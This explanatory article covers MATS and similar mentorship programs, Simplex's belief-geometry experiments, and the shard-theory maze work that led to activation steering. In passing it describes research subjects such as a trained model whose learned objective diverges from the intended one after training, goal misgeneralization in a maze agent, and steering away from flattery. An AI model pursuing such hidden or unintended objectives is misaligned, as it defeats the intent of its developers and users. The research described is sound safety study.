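# How mentorship programs turn alignment theory into parallel empirical projects

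## What are these programs, and why would a theorist join one?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some alignment researchers work mainly on theory, alone or in very small groups. Since 2021, mentorship programs have offered these theorists a group of early-career researchers who work with them for about three months and can turn parts of a theory into experiments. The best-known program is MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that began as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, calls it the largest of its kind.

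Shard theory and developmental interpretability have both gone through this process at some length. Shard theory holds that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, gives an agent many context-dependent drives rather than one unified goal. Mentees working on it helped develop activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a neural network during training, and grew out of a body of mathematics called singular learning theory. It is less clear how relevant the experiments are to the theories, or whether many short projects together produce much progress.

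Alignment theory here means conceptual or mathematical work on why AI systems develop the goals they have and how to make those goals safe. When the founders of MATS, at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), announced their program in December 2021, a reader asked what they meant by the term. SERI answered that it meant reasoning about alignment "from first principles" and not running experiments. Their first example was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It argues that training can produce a model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective, and that this objective may match the intended one during training but differ from it later. The paper supports this claim with definitions and argument, without training a model to test it.

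An empirical project is a bounded piece of research whose main result comes from experiments on trained models. Nina Panickssery did one under Hubinger's mentorship in the summer of 2023, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists the resulting paper, on steering the language model Llama 2. She and her co-authors recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, on pairs of answers in which one showed a behavior, such as flattering the user, and the other did not. They averaged the differences into a vector, added it to the activations while the model ran, and measured how much the behavior changed. A project like this has a model, a measurement and an end point. *Risks from Learned Optimization* has none of these, so someone has to work out which experiment would provide evidence about its claims.

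### Why ordinary hiring suits theory badly

A theorist with an organization can hire researchers directly, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit, did in 2022. Its post *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* described the work as a search for alignment strategies that would hold up however far machine learning scaled and however the models worked internally. It recommended a long technical report to applicants as the best way to learn what the work involved.

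Most theories do not have an organization like ARC to develop them. Few people know any given theory well enough to extend it, and learning it takes time that an employer would have to pay for. The participants in SERI's first trial spent six weeks, at 10 paid hours a week, on Hubinger's reading list and on rewriting and expanding one existing piece of research before he could pick those who would attempt something new. The right combination of skills is also unusual. According to MATS, Abram Demski, who runs a MATS stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, tells applicants that fit is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so a weakness in either greatly reduces it.

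A theorist can also take on a fellow without a detailed job description. An employer normally knows what a new employee will do in the first month, whereas a theorist may have a set of claims and only a rough idea of what to do about them. Demski goes through the current state of his research with his fellows and aims to settle on a topic by the second week, rather than advertising a fixed project. If the topic turns out badly, the fellow has lost a summer, whereas an employer would still have a salaried employee under contract.

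A researcher who lives on a grant or holds a junior university post often can't hire an assistant, because they have no payroll, office or visa sponsor to offer. A mentorship program supplies all three and sets an end date for the arrangement from the start.

### How MATS grew

SERI originally started MATS to train more people to work on alignment theory, not to test theories. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded it with a grant, and Hubinger was the only mentor. The organizers found candidates through the mentors of an introductory course on AI safety. Hubinger chose the texts, judged the essays and decided who went on to two months of research on problems from his list. SERI didn't say how many people took part, but it expected 10 to 15 essays, one from each participant, so the trial group was probably about that size.

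Within a year SERI had a list of 17 mentors for the winter 2022 cohort. Many were theorists, including Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, the main developers of shard theory. MATS says that since the summer of 2022 it has also had a broader aim, to "parallelize the field of AI safety" by supporting many lines of research at once instead of one after another. The case for doing this depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. MATS conceded that if there were more time, slower serial work would look prudent, because growing a field quickly has its own risks.

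The fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars, as MATS then called its fellows. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives the number of mentors as 20 but later lists 23, including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who work on developmental interpretability. By the time Kidd was raising money for 2026, MATS was taking 100 fellows twice a year. The summer 2026 cohort had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the most so far, according to MATS. In autumn 2026 the program moved to three fellowships a year, with its first autumn cohort scheduled for 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4. The next cohort starts on January 19, 2027, and lasts 12 weeks.

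By these figures, there were about three fellows per mentor in 2023–24 and little more than one in summer 2026. MATS has grown more by adding mentors than by giving each mentor more fellows. But mentoring arrangements vary a lot. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), has mentored about 60 fellows, while many of the summer 2026 mentors belonged to one very large shared stream, in which several mentors could supervise a single project.

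By 2023–24, MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and by 2026 it stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Theory is now one of its seven tracks.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has remained a major funder. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants from June 2024 that total $3,382,029. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* records another $2,321,550 from March 2025, to let fellows of one cohort continue their projects. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, limited funding kept MATS from admitting as many scholars as its mentors wanted.

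### From application to extension

A theorist first has to be accepted as a mentor. In 2023–24, prospective mentors filled in a form, and the MATS executives considered how much the agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and what trusted experts thought of the person. Two of their other criteria favored theorists without an institution. One was "exploration value", the chance that an unusual agenda might open up a new paradigm if the field turned out to need one. The other was what the mentor would do without MATS. A professor with a steady supply of doctoral students gained less from the program, so MATS had less reason to choose one. But the budget also depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors, which presumably helps people whose work funders already understand.

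Fellows apply to tracks and then to streams. A track is a broad area of research. The seven are Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. A stream is one mentor, or a small group of mentors, together with their fellows and a shared research agenda. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS ran the selection in three stages:

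- A general application in the late summer, with written answers, two references and a 20-minute reasoning test.
- Central evaluation in September. Applicants to the Empirical track took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, and those who passed chose and ranked streams. Applicants to every other track went straight to choosing streams.
- Review by the mentors in October and early November, often with interviews or work tests. Mentors ranked applicants, and a matching process combined their rankings with the applicants' own.

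So in the Theory track the theorist still judges most of what matters. A theorist who wants experimenters may well recruit through the Empirical track, where applicants first pass through a central filter. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of application data, gives that track's scoring formula for summer 2026. Research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. This weighting is sensible for most work on language models, but it could screen out the people needed for work on a mathematical theory. The filter does save mentors a great deal of reading. The same analysis reports 2,210 completed applications for about 120 offers, or roughly 18 per offer. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants.

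The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally at 40 hours a week. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager employed by MATS follows the project between meetings. How fellows get their topics varies a lot between streams. At ARC, which both hires and mentors through MATS, mentor and fellow choose a project together based on what ARC needs, and most fellows work on more than one. Anthropic's stream begins with a session where researchers pitch projects, and MATS gives fellows about a week to try some before they state their preferences. A stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction and lets the fellow choose the tactics.

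Around the halfway point, fellows submit a research plan. In 2023–24, they had to name the risk that motivated their work, explain how the research would reduce it, and propose a project to do so. A fellow whose experiment is drawn from a theory can use the plan to explain what the experiment is for. The program ends with a symposium where fellows present their results to other researchers. In 2023–24 they gave 10-minute talks, and more recently they have presented posters.

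MATS pays selected fellows to continue for another 6 to 12 months in an extension phase, with more independence from their mentors. It accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. In January 2026, MATS wrote that about 75% of all fellows went on to the extension, and that it selected them based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their plan and presentation. It also wrote that the extension made up about 60% of the total time fellows spent in the program. A good share of these "short projects" therefore run for most of a year, which matters when judging what they can achieve. In 2024, the extension lasted only four months and took 36 scholars.

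### What mentors and fellows gain

The theorist gets several people's full-time work without employing any of them. MATS arranges pay, housing, offices, travel and visas, and handles much of the day-to-day follow-up. Some fellows may also be far better programmers than the theorist. In winter 2023–24, the program paid an outside company to test general programming ability, and 40% of accepted scholars had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. However, the program could afford to test only a minority of each mentor's applicants.

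Fellows receive computing power that a theorist without a laboratory could not easily get elsewhere. For winter 2027, MATS lists $24,000 of it per fellow on its main application page, though its August announcement gave a higher ceiling of $16,000 a month for technical streams.

Supervising scholars still takes the mentor's time. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that taking on one more scholar would have taken away from their own projects. But mentors also named progress on those projects among the most common benefits of taking part, along with helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor and advancing AI safety. A theorist who joins only to get experiments done should expect the time spent on supervision to offset part of the gain.

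The fellow gets a research question and someone experienced to work on it with, which is valuable to a person entering a field with few established career paths. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% of the scholars said independent alignment research with no mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program for 38% of them. Fellows also get free housing, food and a stipend, which is $19,200 for the 12 weeks in winter 2027. Most alumni stay in the field, by the program's own count.

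MATS has recently become more like an institution for senior researchers by offering residencies. Kidd described plans for them to last one to two years, and MATS now takes up to 30 residents a year.

### Other programs

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg) compares projects at MATS with those at SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. SPAR and AI Safety Camp run mostly online and part-time, so a theorist gets fewer hours from each participant but doesn't have to relocate or set aside a season. Anyone with an accepted proposal can lead a team at AI Safety Camp. PIBBSS recruits researchers from fields such as physics, biology and the social sciences, who are more likely to bring their own theories than to build experiments for someone else's.

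AI companies run fellowships too. OpenAI's first fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) notes a preference for "empirically grounded" work. The mentors are OpenAI staff, so an outside theorist could apply as a fellow but could not use the program to recruit a team.

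## How does a theory become several experiments at once?

Each fellow in a theorist's stream needs a question to start on almost immediately, and most theories don't come with such questions. Getting from one to the other usually takes six steps:

1. The theorist picks a claim that has consequences for models people can train today.
2. Someone finds a quantity that should come out differently depending on whether the claim is true, and that software can compute from a model's outputs, activations or weights.
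3. Someone turns that computation into a tool that other people can reuse.
4. The theorist lists projects that apply the tool to a different model, different training data or a different question.
5. Mentor and fellows divide up the list.
6. The fellows get results, and the theorist works out what each result implies about the original claim.

Projects on the list are parallel when they share the tool but don't depend on each other's results. One fellow can measure how a quantity changes during training while another measures it in a different kind of network, and the second project can continue if the first fails. The earlier steps are much harder to split, because nobody can measure the quantity until someone has found it.

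The last step is easy to neglect. A successful experiment can still reveal very little about the theory that led to it, depending on what the theory contributed.

### What a theory can contribute

A theory bears most directly on an experiment when it predicts the result of a measurement, and the opposite result would count against it. Even then, a failed prediction is rarely conclusive, since the network may have been too small or the training too short.

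A theory can also provide a way to measure models. Singular learning theory, for example, provides the local learning coefficient, which measures a model's effective complexity near its current parameters. If a fellow tracks this coefficient during training and gets a surprising value, they would normally revise their description of the network rather than the theory. The results may still count against the theory if they show that the coefficient doesn't measure effective complexity.

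Sometimes a theory only suggests which questions are promising. The theorist thinks a topic matters, a fellow studies it, and the result would have been the same if the theory were false. Such a project may well be more valuable than a careful test of a minor prediction, but its success isn't evidence for the theory. Activation steering came out of work on shard theory, and one has to look at the history to judge whether the theory contributed more than a promising question.

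### Simplex: from Bayes' rule to a shape

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded Simplex, an AI safety research organization. They run a stream together, and Riechers has been both a scholar and a mentor in the program, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*. Their theory is that a network that learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one) will encode its beliefs about the hidden state of whatever produces the text. A belief here is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

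Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a "1" or a "0", and then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. State A emits "1" with probability 0.8, and state B does so with probability 0.2. An observer who knows all this, but sees only the ones and zeros, starts by giving each state a probability of 0.5. Then a "1" arrives. Bayes' rule weights each state by how likely it was to produce that token:

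(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So the source was probably in state A. But it may have switched since, and the probability that it is in A now is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second "1" would raise this to 0.84, while a "0" would lower it to 0.43. The order matters too, since "0" followed by "1" gives 0.57 rather than 0.43. Each sequence therefore has an exact belief that anyone can calculate without looking at a network.

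For any number of hidden states, both steps fit into one formula:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the source emits token x and moves from the first state to the second. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

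With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". With three, it is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences can form an intricate pattern. The theory predicts that the same pattern exists in the network's activations.

Linear regression can test this. A researcher trains a network on the tokens alone, without showing it the hidden states, and then runs many sequences through it. Each sequence yields a list of activations, a, from the network and a belief, b, from the formula. The regression finds the one matrix W and one vector c that bring Wa + c as close as possible to b across all the sequences. If the network encodes the beliefs linearly, a plot of Wa + c will reproduce the predicted pattern.

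In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside the triangle. Using the regression, they found a flat, two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations that closely resembled this fractal. MATS lists the paper under Riechers's name as a fellow.

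A regression with 64 inputs can produce patterns by accident, so the researchers fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the remaining 80%, where the error was similar. They also shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, and the fractal disappeared as the points collapsed to the center of the triangle. The prediction could also have failed because a network can predict perfectly without encoding beliefs linearly, as Rick Goldstein showed by building such a transformer by hand.

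Another problem with simple sources is that finding the belief inside the network can be weak evidence for the theory. In the two-state example, the probability that the next token is "1" equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of state A. The network has to learn the next-token probability anyway, because it is trained to predict it, and the probability of state A can be calculated from that. Mess3 has much the same weakness.

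Shai and colleagues therefore used another source, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on them. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the true beliefs closely matched distances in the network's representation, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. I think this is much better evidence than the fractal. However, the pattern didn't appear in any single layer, only when they joined the activations of all the layers. This doesn't contradict the theory, which doesn't specify a layer, but a theory that did would have been easier to disprove.

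None of the sources had more than five hidden states or three tokens. The experiment also left open whether the networks use the beliefs they encode.

### The projects that followed

Once the formula and the regression were available, other people could start experiments immediately. In June 2024 Simplex held a hackathon with PIBBSS and Apart, an organization that runs research sprints. Three winning entries came from teams that didn't need each other's results. One repeated the test on recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. Another was Goldstein's handmade transformer, and the third examined what happens when a network has too little capacity.

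A year later, Simplex (2025) reported on three larger projects. One was about how a transformer could perform the update at all. Bayesian updating is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before it, but attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, works in parallel. Mateusz Piotrowski, a MATS fellow, did most of the experiments under Shai's mentorship. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) proposed that the first attention layer computes what each earlier token would imply on its own, gives older tokens less weight and adds up the results.

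In the two-state example, a "1" would raise the probability of A by 0.24, and that effect would be multiplied by 0.8 at each further step. After two ones the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192, or about 0.93, while the correct belief is 0.84. After three it is 1.09, which is too high to be a probability, so a later part of the network would have to correct it. In the networks trained on Mess3, the activations just after attention formed a different fractal from the final one, close in shape to what this approximation implies.

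The approximation also predicts when a network will fail. For some settings of Mess3, the discount factor is negative, so a token's effect should change sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network needs at least two attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel) to produce this pattern. Networks with one head did form an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

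Other parts of the theory matched closely only in the middle range of one of Mess3's parameters. Some of the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Piotrowski discovered the algorithm, and the team saw how attention weights decay with distance before deriving the formula for them. The project continued into the MATS extension phase, and Piotrowski and colleagues published it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

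In another of the three projects, Simplex studied why a model's predictions improve over the course of a prompt. It trained networks on flips from many coins with different biases, then gave them flips of a fair coin. An ideal observer's predictions get worse at first, because a chance run of heads makes a biased coin look likely, and later recover. Simplex reports that the networks showed the same temporary rise in error, which was worse in networks trained on more coins. The remaining project used data sources that would take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to describe, but only a few dimensions in a more general mathematical framework that includes quantum theory. The networks' activations matched the smaller description.

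All three started from the 2024 theory, and none had to wait for another. The next study was less parallel, since it reused a source from the project on quantum descriptions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent sources into single tokens. A network could track all combinations of hidden states jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each source separately, which takes 10. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas joint tracking would have needed 135.

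They then added noise, so that tracking the sources separately made the predictions less accurate. The networks still compressed to about 10 dimensions early in training, and expanded later if the noise was strong. The experiment tested two clear alternatives, but it can't separate beliefs from next-token predictions, because each source's belief again corresponds exactly to a prediction about its next output.

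Researchers outside Simplex have also used the regression as a tool. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times longer than in the 2024 experiment. The error in the recovered beliefs fell smoothly, along with the error in the predictions. In a single run of 100 million steps, the belief error eventually rose again and began to level off. This result is a small correction to the theory, because the network was apparently settling on beliefs close to the ideal Bayesian ones but not identical to them. A finite transformer may be unable to express the ideal beliefs exactly.

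The theory is harder to test on ordinary language because nobody knows the hidden states behind it. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to generated text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, moving between neighboring directions around a ring. A small transformer trained on that text encoded beliefs about which direction was active, which a regression recovered with an R² of 0.49. But a comparison model, trained on text in which the directions changed at random, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of what the regression recovered therefore didn't depend on knowing how one hidden state leads to the next, which is the part of the theory that distinguishes it from simply recognizing the current state.

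Other work in 2026 has moved to existing language models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, asks whether models trained on natural text develop similar shapes. Simplex supported the work with a scholarship and computing power. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether models use their beliefs. The test alters the belief representation and checks whether later layers and the output change to match. Altering a belief normally alters the next-token prediction too, which again makes the two hard to separate. The paper reports that changing beliefs in a direction that doesn't affect this prediction still has a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

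*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta, represents a distribution after reading about 100 samples from it. It concludes that standard linear accounts might not describe the resulting geometry adequately. If so, a linear regression could miss or distort such beliefs. Projects that share this tool would also share its faults, so ten results from it would be weaker evidence than ten from unrelated methods.

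Simplex has also mentored a project that hardly involves the theory. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a tiny add-on for the language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on step-by-step solutions from a reasoning model. The add-on had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, yet on three reasoning benchmarks it gave 73% to 90% of the improvement from retraining the whole model. Jake Ward did this work in the eighth MATS cohort. It is a useful finding about how little has to change for a model to reason better, but it doesn't depend on whether networks encode beliefs.

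### Who chooses the project?

A theorist who mentors by assigning projects has the most control over whether the results will bear on the theory. The theorist can pick the tests that matter most, give each to a different fellow and make sure that they don't overlap. But the theorist has to finish the list of tests before the fellows arrive and be right about what is feasible. Fellows also get less practice in choosing a question, which is a large part of what new researchers need to learn.

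Many mentors offer a choice instead. MATS says the mentor of a stream on AI control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) proposes several projects by default but lets fellows pitch their own. It says the mentor of a mathematical stream in London discusses a few problems with each fellow and gives them time to work on each before deciding. A list of projects works particularly well for a theory with a reusable tool. The theorist can check beforehand that each project would reveal something about the theory, and the fellows, who know their own skills better, can choose one they can finish.

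Simplex gives its fellows more freedom than that. An earlier description of the stream in MATS's listing included suggested topics, such as in-context learning, behavior on unfamiliar data and networks trained by reinforcement learning, but the stream was for people who would lead a relevant project of their choice. Shai and Riechers first meet the fellows in person to teach them the theory. This order seems sensible because someone who doesn't yet understand the theory can't tell whether an idea would test it.

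In some streams, the idea comes mostly from the fellow. According to MATS, a stream on the moral status of AI systems looks for applicants who already have ideas about the topic, and the mentor then discusses those ideas with them. This makes sense when finding the right formulation is part of the research. In an empirical project, though, the mentor has to use some of a limited number of meetings to work out how the idea connects to the theory, and the connection may end up loose.

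Choosing also takes time, up to two weeks in a stream like Demski's. In a 10-week program, that leaves eight weeks for the experiment, only about three of them before the research plan is due at the halfway point.

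## Did shard theory lead to activation steering?

Alex Turner proposed a project for his first MATS stream himself, in the winter of 2022–23, rather than leaving the choice to the fellows. The idea came from shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope had worked on for most of the previous year. The experiment yielded an early form of activation steering, and within months the team had applied the method to a language model. Turner gives shard theory some of the credit. He has a good case that the theory led the team to run the experiment, but the technique itself had other sources.

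### What shard theory claims

Shard theory began as a theory of human values and was later applied to AI. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, describes these values as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. Turner and Pope call each such influence a shard. Suppose a person tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the person's reward center, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. Those thoughts then influence the person's decisions more in similar situations.

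Turner extends this to trained networks. A network computes abstractions from its input, such as whether a sentence is about cars, and some of its circuits come to influence decisions only when certain abstractions are active. The network's behavior results from the combined effect of these circuits, rather than from choosing the best means to one fixed goal.

Many older arguments about AI risk start with what an AI system's goal will be and proceed to what a very capable system would do to achieve it. Turner's doctoral work contributed to that tradition by proving that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. He now worries that this result misleads people, because the proofs treat reward as the agent's goal. In shard theory, reward only strengthens circuits during training, and what those circuits favor is a separate question.

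The theory also includes a rule of thumb that shards tend to be active in circumstances similar to those in which they were reinforced. Turner's example is that people care more about someone they can see, probably because they learned to care about others mostly in their company. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes the general aim as explaining how an agent's history of reinforcement relates to the values it learns. Udell wrote it at SERI MATS, mentored by John Wentworth, before Turner had his own stream.

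None of this explains how an experimenter could recognize a shard inside a network. Turner has since said that he should have set out his claims as separate propositions, and that "shard frame" would have been a better name. He proposed the maze project to make the theory more precise.

### The maze experiment

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) stud
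ies an existing network, so the team did not have to train one. It was one of 15 that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Langosco's group was studying goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal once it leaves training. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and for the chosen network it was always within a five-by-five block of squares there. The network has 3.5 million parameters, receives a picture of the whole maze, and picks one of four directions or no move. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right in others.

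Team members wrote down their predictions as they went, to guard against hindsight bias. They also published their questions so that readers could make their own predictions before seeing the answers. The Pond, Turner's website, dates the questions March 1, 2023, ten days before the main results. In one question, they asked how likely it was that the network planned toward a single objective, and how likely it was that it had several goals that different contexts activated.

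Turner had proposed one behavioral test before the project began. An agent that discounts rewards by how long they take to reach should respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not its straight-line distance. If shards activate in circumstances like those of past reinforcement, the mouse should be more attracted to cheese that is closer in a straight line, even when the path is just as long.

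It did. Mini and colleagues recorded where the mouse went in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. A logistic regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still helped predict the outcome after they controlled for path length, and the findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks from the same set.

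Other results fit the theory less well. The team expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when the fork was far from the top-right corner, because those mazes look less like training. After controlling for the other distances in the regression, they found the opposite and had no explanation. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team first dismissed these as exceptions and later concluded that the network had more than two goals. That may be true, but a theory that allows any number of shards can accommodate almost any such exception.

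The straight-line result is the best evidence for shard theory in this line of work. Turner predicted it, and the usual view of an agent as maximizing discounted reward gave no reason to expect it. But the network's architecture might also explain the result. The network is convolutional, so it processes the image through small windows and passes information only a short distance per layer. Such a network might respond more to nearby cheese whatever its goals were. There would also be no such pattern to explain if the network reached the cheese in nearly every new maze, although Turner expected the behavior to survive many small changes to the training.

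### The cheese vector

The team also tried editing the network's activations. Turner suggested giving it two pictures of the same maze, with the mouse on its starting square in both and the cheese in only one. They recorded the 32,768 activations about halfway through the network for each picture and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is the cheese vector. They then let the mouse move, and at every step changed the activations as follows:

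a′ = a + α(p − q)

Here a stands for the activations at the current step, p for those recorded with the cheese present, q for those recorded without it, and a′ for what the rest of the network receives. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. On the starting square, a equals p, so a′ is exactly q. Once the mouse has moved, a and p no longer cancel, and the edit was not guaranteed to have a sensible effect.

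Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. When the team added random numbers of a similar size instead, the mouse's movements became incoherent, so damage to the network alone didn't explain the effect.

They first thought the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another, unless the cheese was in nearly the same place in both. Peli Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector kept the network from detecting the cheese at that location. This would explain both failures, since the vector would be specific to one location and adding it would do little to a network that already detects the cheese there.

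Grietzer then looked through the activations that the vector affected and found a channel, a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, whose positive values tracked the cheese's location in the maze. Eleven of the layer's 128 channels tracked it this way. By setting a single number in one of these grids to 5.5, the team could often send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, though some parts were much harder to reach than others.

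To check what the eleven channels carried, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly the location of the cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other circuits for finding it.

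Turner also reported a second vector, which drew the mouse to the top-right corner. Applying both vectors together made the mouse ignore the cheese and go further into the corner. This fits the claim that an agent's goals have parts that researchers can manipulate separately. But subtracting the corner vector didn't keep the mouse away from the corner, just as adding the cheese vector hadn't made it seek cheese.

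MATS supported two of the paper's six authors, Ulisse Mini and Grietzer. Mini built the maze editor and proposed the plots that show which way the mouse tends to go from each square, and Grietzer worked on the behavioral statistics. Their mentor came up with the idea of subtracting activations.

### Activation addition in GPT-2

In January 2023, Turner had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes. He estimated a 60% chance that the same arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% in early March, after some other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% a few days later. In May the team published results on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

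Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call the method activation addition. It has five steps:

1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter one chosen layer. In GPT-2-XL, there are 1,600 numbers for every token.
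3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love".
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, which sets the strength of the effect.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the result to the activations at the first few tokens, and let the run continue.

As a formula:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The user's prompt produces the activations h, the two contrasting prompts produce h₊ and h₋, and c is the coefficient.

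Suppose each token had only two activations. If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1), and multiplying it by a coefficient of 5 gives (10, −5). If the user's prompt produces (4, 6), adding this vector means the next layer receives (14, 1) instead. The model's weights don't change, and anyone can reuse the vector on other prompts.

GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with a vector of this kind it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

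Turner and colleagues acknowledged choosing the best of three examples for their first write-up, so their measurements are more informative. A vector they made for weddings improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings and left its predictions on other sentences about as good as before. With the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% normally. Vectors for other topics had a weaker effect, raising the relevance of the text by 5% to 20%, and the one for art did worse than that. The team also spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one.

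A later version of the paper tests steering on two newer models, OPT and Llama 3. The average toxicity score of OPT's text fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text also became less fluent. Llama 3's score fell from 0.114 to 0.108. These reductions are modest, though the vector took only a pair of prompts to make.

Turner describes this as work by his MATS team, but Mini is the only author who gives MATS as an affiliation. The stream had become the center of a wider collaboration, and the other authors included independent researchers and staff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the University of Bristol and Anthropic.

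### From one pair of prompts to many, and then to none

A single pair of prompts differs in more than the intended property. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually occur in, and the vector picks up all of it. Nina Panickssery's Llama 2 project, which she published under the name Rimsky, dealt with this by averaging. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used many contrasting pairs of answers and computed

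v = (1/n) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

where n is the number of pairs. If one activation differs by 3, −1 and 4 in three pairs, its entry in v is 2. Accidental differences tend to cancel as the number of pairs grows, while whatever the pairs have in common remains.

They also changed where they added the vector, from the first few tokens to every token after the user's prompt. Panickssery reasoned that a less noisy vector should act as a general push toward one kind of output, so there was less reason to expect any one position to be special. The team used multiple-choice questions to measure how a positive coefficient strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it.

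Turner was a co-author, but the project belonged to Hubinger's stream, which didn't work on shard theory. Steering had moved there within months of the GPT-2 results, and people can use Panickssery's method without accepting shard theory or even knowing about it.

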